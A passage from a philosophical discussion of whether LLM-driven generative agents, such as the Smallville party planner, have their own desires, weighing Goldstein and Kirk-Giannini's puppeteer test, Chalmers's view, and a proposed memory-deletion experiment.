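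Whether the party planner passes Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's test depends on its language model. If the model has no mental states, it is not a puppeteer, and the agent may have desires. If the model has beliefs about what the party planner would do, the agent looks like a marionette. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a language model without an agent's files has stable enough desires to count as an agent. But a puppeteer in their sense needs only thoughts about the puppet's behaviour, and on their more generous theories a model can fairly easily have such beliefs. The theories that support attributing desires to the agent therefore also make it harder for the agent to pass the test.

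They could answer that the language model isn't another being. They compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex, and a woman doesn't become a marionette because part of her brain plans how her arm will move. This is a good reply if the model and the files together make up one agent. But the same language model runs every resident of Smallville, whereas a cortex belongs to one person. The residents look like the network's characters if the network is a single mind, but if each separate stream of text and memory can have desires, as Chalmers's view suggests, the party planner is a better candidate for having its own.

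To test how much depends on the sentence itself, researchers could delete the party goal after a few days and leave the agent's other memories alone. If the agent stopped planning the party at once, the goal was probably only in that sentence. If it kept planning because it remembered inviting people and had concluded that it valued keeping its promises, then a standard that no programmer had written would be guiding its plans. The objector could still say that the language model was working out what a person who valued promises would do.
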